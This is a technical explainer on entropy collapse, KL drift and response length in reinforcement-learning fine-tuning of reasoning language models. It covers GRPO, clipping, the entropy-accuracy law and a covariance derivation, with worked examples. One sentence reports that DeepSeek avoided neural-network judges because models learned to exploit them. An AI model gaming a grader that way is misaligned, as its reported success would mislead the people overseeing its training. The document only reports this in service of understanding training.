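# Entropy Collapse and KL Drift in Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Reasoning

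## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the quantities that are tracked

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model that reasons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers to problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make right answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that during such training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

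The same training has side effects. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Researchers call the model being trained, viewed as this set of probabilities, the policy. During training, the policy usually becomes more certain of its next token, so its entropy falls. Entropy collapse is when entropy drops to near zero early in training and the model answers a question in almost the same way every time. The policy also moves away from the base model, the model from which training started. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its growth is called KL drift. Response length also changes, often by a lot.

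### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, called rollouts, by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. The sampling must be random because identical responses would leave nothing to compare. Each update of R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of 512 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each.

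A program then scores the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes the typical cases. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer. For code, it runs the submitted function against unit tests. A correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. A later training recipe, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. Neither recipe grades the mathematical reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

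The raw score matters less than how it compares with the rest of the group. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator gives 1.62 and −0.54.) *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages stay the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale.

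Finally, the optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a wrong step that is later corrected, the update reinforces the wrong step too.

Rarer outcomes get larger advantages in magnitude. If only one of the eight responses had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65 and that of each wrong response −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight right in about two groups out of three, so fewer groups contribute as the model improves. *DAPO* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both discard groups with uniform results, and *DAPO* keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed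 results.

### The GRPO objective

The algorithm just described is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In full, the optimiser seeks parameters θ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

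The symbols have these meanings:

- 𝔼 is the average over questions *q* and over the groups of responses sampled for them.
- *G* is the number of responses in a group, *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the *i*-th response in tokens, and *t* counts through those tokens.
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy as it stands now, and π<sub>old</sub> is the version that generated the responses.
- *r<sub>i,t</sub>* is the probability ratio: the probability π<sub>θ</sub> gives to token *t* of response *i*, divided by the probability π<sub>old</sub> gave it.
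- *A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage.
- ε is the clip range, by default 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen model from which the policy should not stray too far. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence between the two, and β sets how heavily it counts.

The minimum and the clip together limit how far the optimiser pushes each token's probability. If a token had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it and its advantage is positive, the optimiser raises the probability until it passes 0.36, where the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the gradient of the first term becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the push down stops below 0.24. When a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient that corrects it is not clipped. The clip range varies between recipes. *DAPO*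 widens the upper side to 0.28 to keep entropy from collapsing. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of its later R1 model, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before clipping begins and never clips a decrease.

GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose objective has the same clipped core:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\big]$$

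PPO differs from GRPO mostly in how it computes the advantage. It trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each token, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. PPO for language models also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the objective. GRPO doesn't need the second network, which saves a good deal of memory and helps explain its popularity.

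Many papers that report results with GRPO use a modified version. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) follows *DAPO* in dropping the KL term and in averaging over all tokens in the group instead of first averaging within each response. This averaging gives every token equal weight, whereas the original formula counts a token in a 100-token response ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response.

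### On-policy and off-policy updates

An update is on-policy when the responses are sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used on-policy updates, sampling 64 responses per question and making one update per batch. At that update, π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>old</sub> are the same, so every ratio is 1 and, as Lambert points out, clipping has no effect.

Generating text is slow, so trainers often make several updates from each batch. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and splits the 8,192 responses into sixteen mini-batches, with one update for each. Only the first update is on-policy. The later ones are off-policy, and by the sixteenth, the responses come from a policy fifteen updates older than the current one. The probability ratio is meant to correct for this mismatch.

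Asynchronous training adds to the gap because the machines that generate responses often use slightly outdated parameters. They generate continuously while other machines update the parameters, so that training doesn't have to wait for one very long answer to finish. Lambert also notes that even with identical parameters, the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

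### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a next-token distribution with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If the model gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. An even split between two tokens has 0.693 nats, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has 0.056, and certainty has zero.

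Token entropy, labeled simply "entropy" in most training logs, is the average of this quantity over all tokens in the sampled responses. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its token entropy fell from 0.366 nats before training to 0.018 after GRPO with four updates per batch.

Average token entropy does not show how uncertainty is distributed across tokens. In reasoning text, an average of 0.07 nats could mean mild uncertainty at every position, or complete certainty at nine positions out of ten and an even choice between two tokens at the tenth.

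Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole responses, so each *p* is now the probability of a complete response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a response has two tokens, each chosen independently from two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the four possible responses have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The sequence entropy is 0.650 nats, twice the token entropy. In general, sequence entropy equals token entropy multiplied by average response length, so the two can move in opposite directions when length changes. If a policy's average response grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens while its token entropy falls from 0.3 to 0.1 nats, its sequence entropy rises from 150 to 200 nats.

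Even when token entropy is near zero, many different responses are possible. At 0.018 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens still has 18 nats of sequence entropy, as much as a uniform choice among about 65 million responses. These responses would differ in only a few places, so they would look nearly identical to a reader. Token entropy follows variety of wording fairly closely. In four runs with different entropy settings, Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between token entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the model's answers to AIME problems. It is harder to say whether token entropy follows variety of method, since one argument can be worded in many ways.

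Sampling temperature changes entropy without any training. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5 a split of 0.9 to 0.1 sharpens to 0.988 to 0.012, and at *T* = 2 it flattens to 0.75 to 0.25. Trainers mostly generate rollouts at *T* = 1, though DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the last stage of training R1 because higher values produced incoherent text.

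### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same options. For the policy π and a base model π<sub>0</sub>,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_j \pi_j\ln\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{0,j}}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the base model is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

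KL depends on the order of the two distributions, and putting the base model first gives 0.511 nats for the same pair. RLVR papers nearly always put the policy first, a direction known as reverse KL, which weights each option by how often the policy now uses it. Reverse KL therefore stays small when the policy abandons an option. If the policy drops one of two equally likely tokens, reverse KL is 0.693 nats, whereas the opposite direction would give infinity. Reverse KL is larger when the policy takes up something the base model almost never did. Putting probability 0.5 on a token to which the base model gave 0.001 produces 2.76 nats.

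As with entropy, some papers report KL per token and others per response, and the per-response figure can be a thousand times the per-token one. Trainers estimate KL from sampled tokens instead of summing over the whole vocabulary, and the choice of estimator also matters.

### Why entropy and KL can part ways

If the base model spreads its probability evenly, entropy and KL add up to a constant, so KL grows by exactly as much as entropy falls. In the example above, 0.325 and 0.368 add up to 0.693. Real base models are far from even, so the change in one does not determine the change in the other.

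| Base model | Policy | Entropy of base (nats) | Entropy of policy (nats) | KL, policy from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.758 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.105 |

In the second row, the policy has swapped the base model's probabilities, so it is far from the base model but its entropy is unchanged. In the third row, the policy puts even more probability on the base model's most likely option. Its entropy falls by 83%, but its KL from the base model is only 0.071 nats. Putting all the probability on that option would raise the KL to only 0.105 nats. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent entropy collapse where the base model already strongly favours one option, and an entropy bonus does little to keep a policy near its base model.

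### Accuracy: avg@k and pass@k

Because sampling is random, one answer per problem gives a noisy estimate of accuracy. Evaluators therefore draw *k* answers per problem and report avg@k, the average accuracy over them, or pass@k, the chance that at least one is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability 0.25, avg@8 is 25% on average and pass@8 is 1 − 0.75<sup>8</sup> ≈ 90%.

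Avg@k and pass@k can rank models differently. A model that solves every problem a quarter of the time has an average accuracy of 25% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest scores 30% on both. The second model is better by avg@k, but sampling it more would not solve any more problems. This is why pass@k interests people who worry about lost variety.

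In the run by Jin and colleagues with one update per batch, avg@64 on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.0% to 28.8%, but pass@64 rose only from 60.0% to 63.3%, or one more problem out of thirty. On IF-Eval, an instruction-following test not used in training, avg@64 rose from 22.7% to 30.2% while pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. Sampling settings affect both scores, so comparisons across papers need care. Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. *DAPO* used the same temperature in its evaluations but sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least 70% of the probability. Under that rule, a token with probability 0.9 is always chosen.

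### Reading entropy, KL and length together

Practitioners plot entropy, KL and response length together because each curve alone is ambiguous. Entropy may fall because the model has learned which steps work, or because the responses in each group have become so alike that they leave the optimiser nothing to compare. It may rise because the model is exploring or because its output is degrading. *DAPO* reports that entropy and length rose together in training with the original per-response averaging, and links this to overlong responses full of gibberish and repeated words.

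Response length can also be misleading. R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, which DeepSeek took as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but the sharp jump in both length and accuracy at step 8,200 came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

Lambert notes that a very large KL value can indicate a bug or a broken model. A small value is less informative because it depends on the reference model. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The KL term in its objective therefore measured distance from a recent snapshot and could stay low even if the policy had drifted far from the base model. Many newer recipes omit the KL term, so their logs contain no KL curve unless someone computes it separately.

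## How entropy changes during training and whether it predicts accuracy

Without entropy control, token entropy usually falls steeply at the start of training while accuracy climbs, and then both level off. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) document this pattern most broadly, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and programming problems. Every run started from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning and used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty.

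On average across the eleven runs, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

Much of the entropy lost in the steep early phase seems to be of little value. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked correct and wrong responses separately. Wrong responses had higher entropy from the start and lost it faster. The tokens whose entropy fell most had nothing to do with mathematics, while digits, brackets and formula commands became more common. Over the same period, fewer responses mixed languages, repeated themselves or failed to give a single boxed answer. So entropy falls as accuracy rises early on partly because the model stops producing text that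 was very unlikely to earn a reward.

After that phase, learning is much more selective. Deng and colleagues found that an update changed the probability of over 99% of tokens by less than 0.06, and that the larger changes were mainly in high-entropy tokens.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues found that a single formula described the relation between entropy and accuracy in all their runs:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

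*R* is accuracy on the test problems and *H* is token entropy on the training prompts. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to one model and dataset, and these two constants were enough to describe more than 200 measurements. *a* sets how much accuracy rises as entropy falls. Near zero entropy, a drop of 0.01 nats goes with a gain of about 0.01 × *a*. *b* shifts the curve up or down. When entropy reaches zero, *e<sup>H</sup>* is 1 and accuracy is *b* − *a*, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling.

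Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.9. Accuracy is then 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 46% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats can therefore gain at most four more points.

The formula can also predict accuracy later in training. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to calculate accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming, and the error at the final step was 0.5% and 1.9%. Calculating accuracy at a later step requires the entropy at that step, but a trainer can calculate the ceiling in advance because it depends only on the two constants.

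The constants hardly changed when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different algorithms, but they did change with the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they also varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so a few runs on small models could in principle predict the accuracy ceiling of a larger one.

However, a good fit doesn't show whether the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy or both result from the same learning. Between 0 and 0.5 nats, *e<sup>H</sup>* is nearly a straight line, so the formula amounts to accuracy rising roughly linearly as entropy falls. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and level off at the same time will fit such a line well. Testing for causation requires changing the entropy and measuring the effect on accuracy.

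### Holding entropy at its initial level

Jin and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 training prompts before training (0.366 nats) and used that value as a target, adding an entropy bonus whenever the policy's entropy fell below it. Entropy dropped sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around the target.

Accuracy kept rising anyway, and this run finished with an avg@64 of 34.0% on AIME 2024. Accuracy for ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch rose quickly, then levelled off and finished at 31.4%. The table compares some of the runs. Its mathematics column averages five benchmarks. LiveCodeBench tests programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

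| Run (Jin and colleagues) | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | LiveCodeBench, avg@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Upper clip limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |

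In mathematics, entropy made little difference to final accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained nineteen variants whose final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of sixty, while their average mathematics accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. The two most accurate variants had entropies of 0.187 and 0.017 nats. Every variant improved on the untrained model by more than 20 points, so the improvement evidently doesn't depend on losing entropy. It is harder to tell from these runs whether keeping entropy high helps, since the advantage on AIME 2024 shrinks to 0.4 points over the five benchmarks.

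In programming, by contrast, the five variants with the lowest entropy were also the five best on LiveCodeBench. Jin and colleagues measured the relation with rank correlations, which are +1 if accuracy always rises with entropy and −1 if it always falls. For avg@64, the correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on the instruction-following test IF-Eval. It was +0.42 on AIME 2024 and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the other four mathematics benchmarks.

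The correlation with entropy also depends on the metric. For pass@64, it was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from +0.13 to +0.59, but −0.32 on IF-Eval. One therefore cannot infer even the direction of the effect from a model's entropy without knowing the task and the metric.

Sampling temperature may explain part of the LiveCodeBench result. Jin and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a low-entropy policy samples fewer bad tokens, and a single bad token can break a program. If so, sampling from a high-entropy model at a lower temperature could recover some of the difference.

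### Comparing training methods

Another way to test entropy as a predictor is to train the same model with several methods and check whether ranking them by entropy also ranks them by accuracy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, did this with six training objectives on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared GRPO and DAPO with four objectives that influence entropy more directly: Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to slow the loss of entropy, and two GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. Each run made one pass over the same 8,000 problems, with eight responses per prompt. To save memory, Yu and colleagues trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the model's parameters. They scored each model on one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

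The entropy ranking did not match the accuracy ranking at either 3B or 7B. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies among the 3B models but had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.4%. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average, 35.7%.

With GTPO, entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training, yet the finished models scored 61.0% (3B) and 71.0% (7B) on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The models scored 48.6% and 36.0% before training, and those trained with GRPO scored 63.8% and 71.8%.

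Yu and colleagues ran each method with only one random seed, which weakens these comparisons. AIME has thirty problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A MATH500 score around 64% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the six 3B models differ by only 4.4 points from best to worst. Noise alone could reorder models that close together, so the lack of order is fairly weak evidence. GTPO's gains over the untrained models, however, are much too large to be noise.

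GTPO's result is consistent with the formula, under which a policy reaches its highest accuracy at zero entropy. But it is evidence against the common belief that a run has failed once its entropy collapses. GTPO training did reduce performance under repeated sampling, lowering pass@64 on MATH500 from 92.8% to 85.6% for the 3B model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the 7B model.

Larger runs contradict the formula more directly. If a model and its training data fixed *a* and *b*, two runs with equal entropy would be equally accurate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two runs of one recipe with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 responses. Their entropy was nearly identical at every step, but the run with the larger batch was much more accurate on downstream tests throughout. A curve fitted to each run's pass rate on held-out problems levels off at 0.645 for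 the larger batch and 0.610 for the smaller one.

Runs that differ in entropy can also reach similar accuracy. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) describes GRPO training on geometry problems from three starting points, two with low entropy and one with high entropy. The high-entropy run still had higher entropy than the other two late in training. The three models' final pass@16 scores were 72.4%, 73.4% and 73.5%, with no statistically clear difference between them.

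### Separating correct and failed responses

Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for why token entropy is such a poor guide to accuracy. The average mixes two kinds of response. If *p* is the share of responses that are correct, then

$$H_{\text{token}}=p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{failed}}$$

where *H*<sub>correct</sub> and *H*<sub>failed</sub> are the average token entropies of correct and failed responses.

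Suppose failed responses average 0.6 nats of entropy per token and correct ones 0.3. At a pass rate of 50%, average token entropy is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 nats. If training raises the pass rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 nats. This is a drop of more than a quarter, even though correct responses are as varied as before.

Very different models can also have the same overall entropy. A policy that solves 30% of its problems, with a token entropy of 0.19 nats in correct responses and 0.39 in failed ones, has an overall token entropy of 0.33 nats too.

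The formula gives each response equal weight. Many training logs average over all tokens instead, so long responses count more. If failed responses in the example were twice as long as correct ones, the logged entropy would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 nats.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, failed responses had higher entropy than correct ones in all twelve trained models. Hard questions alone could have produced this result, since models are more uncertain on them and fail them more often. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least eight correct and eight failed responses, which left 40 to 57 questions per model. Failed responses still had higher entropy in all twelve models, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Deng and colleagues that wrong responses start with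 more entropy and lose it faster.

However, a rising pass rate can explain only a limited decline in entropy. In the example, a policy that solved every problem would still have an entropy of 0.3 nats. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with four updates per batch, entropy fell to a twentieth of its initial value. A shift from failed to correct responses could account for that drop only if failed responses initially had at least twenty times the entropy of correct ones. For entropy to fall that far, the policy must also have become more certain within each kind of response.

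Yu and colleagues derive a similar formula for sequence entropy:

$$H_{\text{sequence}}=H_{\text{outcome}}+p\,H^{\text{seq}}_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H^{\text{seq}}_{\text{failed}}$$

The extra term, *H*<sub>outcome</sub>, is the uncertainty about whether a response will be correct. It is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals 0.693 nats, and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. Even its maximum is tiny compared with the tens or hundreds of nats of entropy in a long response.

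Entropy within correct responses also reflects both the choice of solution strategy and the choice of words for a given strategy. Losing variety in wording may be harmless, but Yu and colleagues found that all their trained models had lost some variety in strategy too.

Token entropy can rise while the variety of strategies shrinks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a numerical example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14. The policy concentrates on fewer strategies but spreads its probability more widely within them.

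### Runs in which entropy rises

Entropy usually falls during training, but it can also rise. In mathematics training, the most common cause of a rise is a raised upper clip limit, as in *DAPO*, though the effect depends on the model. *DCPO* (2025) compares clipping methods on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It reports that entropy under *DAPO* fell on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, much as it did under GRPO, but rose with large fluctuations on the other models.

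Preventing collapse in this way doesn't guarantee that accuracy will keep improving. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a raised clip limit kept entropy up, but accuracy still stalled later in training. Early responses used a variety of reflective words, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Between steps 80 and 200, these gave way to rigid templates built around "so" and "let", even as entropy grew. *CE-GPPO* (2025) tests settings that retain part of the gradient from clipped tokens. In a 1.5B model whose entropy fell too fast, accuracy dropped quickly once entropy fell below a certain level. In a 7B model, one setting made entropy rise steadily early in training with no clear gain in accuracy. The best 7B setting kept entropy more stable.

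In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of entropy from that of useful feedback by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip. On MATH500, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined when they used clipping, while entropy rose and accuracy often improved when they did not. Falling entropy was not always harmful, though. A version of Llama-8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved under random rewards with clipping on. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME papers, its accuracy fluctuated for twenty passes through the data without meaningful improvement. They conclude that neither a rise nor a fall in entropy determines performance. Because random rewards are unusual and individual runs varied a lot, these results are weak evidence of how large the effects would be with real rewards.

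Experiments with real rewards support the same conclusion. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, adjusting the weights of correct and wrong responses separately. Adjusting the weight of correct responses gave higher entropy than the baseline, and adjusting the weight of wrong responses gave lower entropy, but both improved accuracy. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy.

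Rising entropy looks more worrying in agents, models that act over many turns in an environment. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) covers Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on simulated household tasks, online shopping and search. Entropy typically surged after the reward plateaued, and in the shopping task Llama's reward then dropped abruptly. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on command-line tasks. Reward improved and later fell, while entropy rose substantially. The trained model solved 11.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, down from 15.3% before reinforcement learning. In cases like these, rising entropy more likely reflects a deteriorating policy than useful exploration.

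### How far the law applies

Cui and colleagues cautioned that their formula might not hold generally, since studies with other starting models, or with training data not generated by the policy, had found different entropy patterns. They also found no relation between entropy and accuracy when they intervened to control entropy. With KL-Cov, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 45.8% for GRPO, while keeping considerably more entropy. Under the formula with the same *a* and *b*, higher entropy would have meant lower accuracy.

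The formula is therefore best understood as describing one training recipe applied to one model and dataset, with entropy left to fall freely. Within those limits, it summarises a run well and gives an early estimate of where accuracy will level off, which helps in deciding whether to continue an expensive run. But the model alone does not determine that ceiling, since changing the batch size or the treatment of a few tokens can raise it. Because accuracy can rise while entropy stays level, the formula is not a reason to lower entropy on purpose.

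There is some theoretical support for the shape of the curve. Rearranging the formula and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(b-R)=\ln a+H$$

so the logarithm of the remaining gap rises in a straight line with entropy, with a slope of 1. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* derives a law of the same form from a mathematical model of how strategies compete for probability during training. The slope in that law is 1/κ, where κ is a constant of the model, so the formula of Cui and colleagues corresponds to κ = 1. However, *H* in the derived law is entropy over strategies. Since token entropy can move the opposite way, the derivation doesn't explain why the formula should hold for the number in a training log.

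Entropy may still affect what a model can learn next. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods that kept more entropy during training reached higher final accuracy. The effect was stronger on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, than on AIME. The paper suggests that the Qwen3 models already had so much preparation for AIME-style problems that training mostly sharpened existing solutions, whereas AppWorld required them to discover new ones.

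The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on one of the two tasks and then on the other. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while those trained with DAPO or with the paper's own method, REPO, began it with ample entropy and continued to explore. The methods differ in more than entropy, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that a policy with collapsed entropy can score well on its current task and still be a poor starting point for training on another.

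## Why policy updates lower entropy

An update lowers entropy when it shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, and raises it when it shifts probability towards rare ones. In RLVR, updates usually lower entropy overall, because the tokens to which a model gives high probability tend to lead to correct answers. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance, adapting a derivation by Jiacai Liu. Most later explanations of entropy collapse build on their formula or try to correct it.

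### The covariance formula

A language model does not output probabilities directly. For each possible next token *a* it computes a score *z<sub>a</sub>*, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δ*z<sub>a</sub>*. To first order, which means ignoring squares and higher powers of the change, the probabilities change by

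$$\Delta p_a\approx p_a\big(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}\big),\qquad \overline{\Delta z}=\sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

The derivative of the entropy *H* with respect to *p<sub>a</sub>* is −(ln *p<sub>a</sub>* + 1), so

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a \Delta p_a(\ln p_a+1)=-\sum_a \Delta p_a\ln p_a$$

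The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the expression for Δ*p<sub>a</sub>* gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a\big(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}\big)=-\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\ln p_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to get larger logit increases than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls.

The size of each logit change depends on the algorithm. In the ordinary ("vanilla") policy gradient with learning rate η, the logit of token *a* changes by η times *p<sub>a</sub>*(*A<sub>a</sub>* − average advantage). The average advantage at a position is zero, which leaves Δ*z<sub>a</sub>* = η*p<sub>a</sub>A<sub>a</sub>* and

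$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\ln p_a,\ p_aA_a\big)$$

The natural policy gradient measures a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the parameters move. This cancels the factor *p<sub>a</sub>*, so Δ*z<sub>a</sub>* = η*A<sub>a</sub>* and

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\ln p_a,\ A_a\big)$$

Trainers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it requires second-order calculations that take a lot of compute. But its formula is simpler, and Cui and colleagues use it to decide which tokens to restrain.

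The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions. It gives every position in every text its own independent logits (a "tabular softmax" policy), whereas a real network shares weights across positions, so an update at one position also moves the logits at others. It holds only for small steps. It ignores that the policy writes different texts as it learns, which changes the positions in the average. The two gradient forms also assume plain gradient steps, while most trainers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

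### A two-token example

Take a position with two possible tokens, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and suppose only the likely one leads to a correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.9. The likely token has an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the unlikely one has 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. (These advantages omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

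The average advantage is zero, so the covariance under the natural gradient is just the average of log-probability times advantage:

$$0.9\times(-0.105)\times0.1+0.1\times(-2.303)\times(-0.9)=+0.198$$

Entropy falls by approximately 0.198η nats. For a step of η = 0.1, the formula gives a drop of 0.0198 nats, and the exact drop is 0.0194, from 0.3251 to 0.3057.

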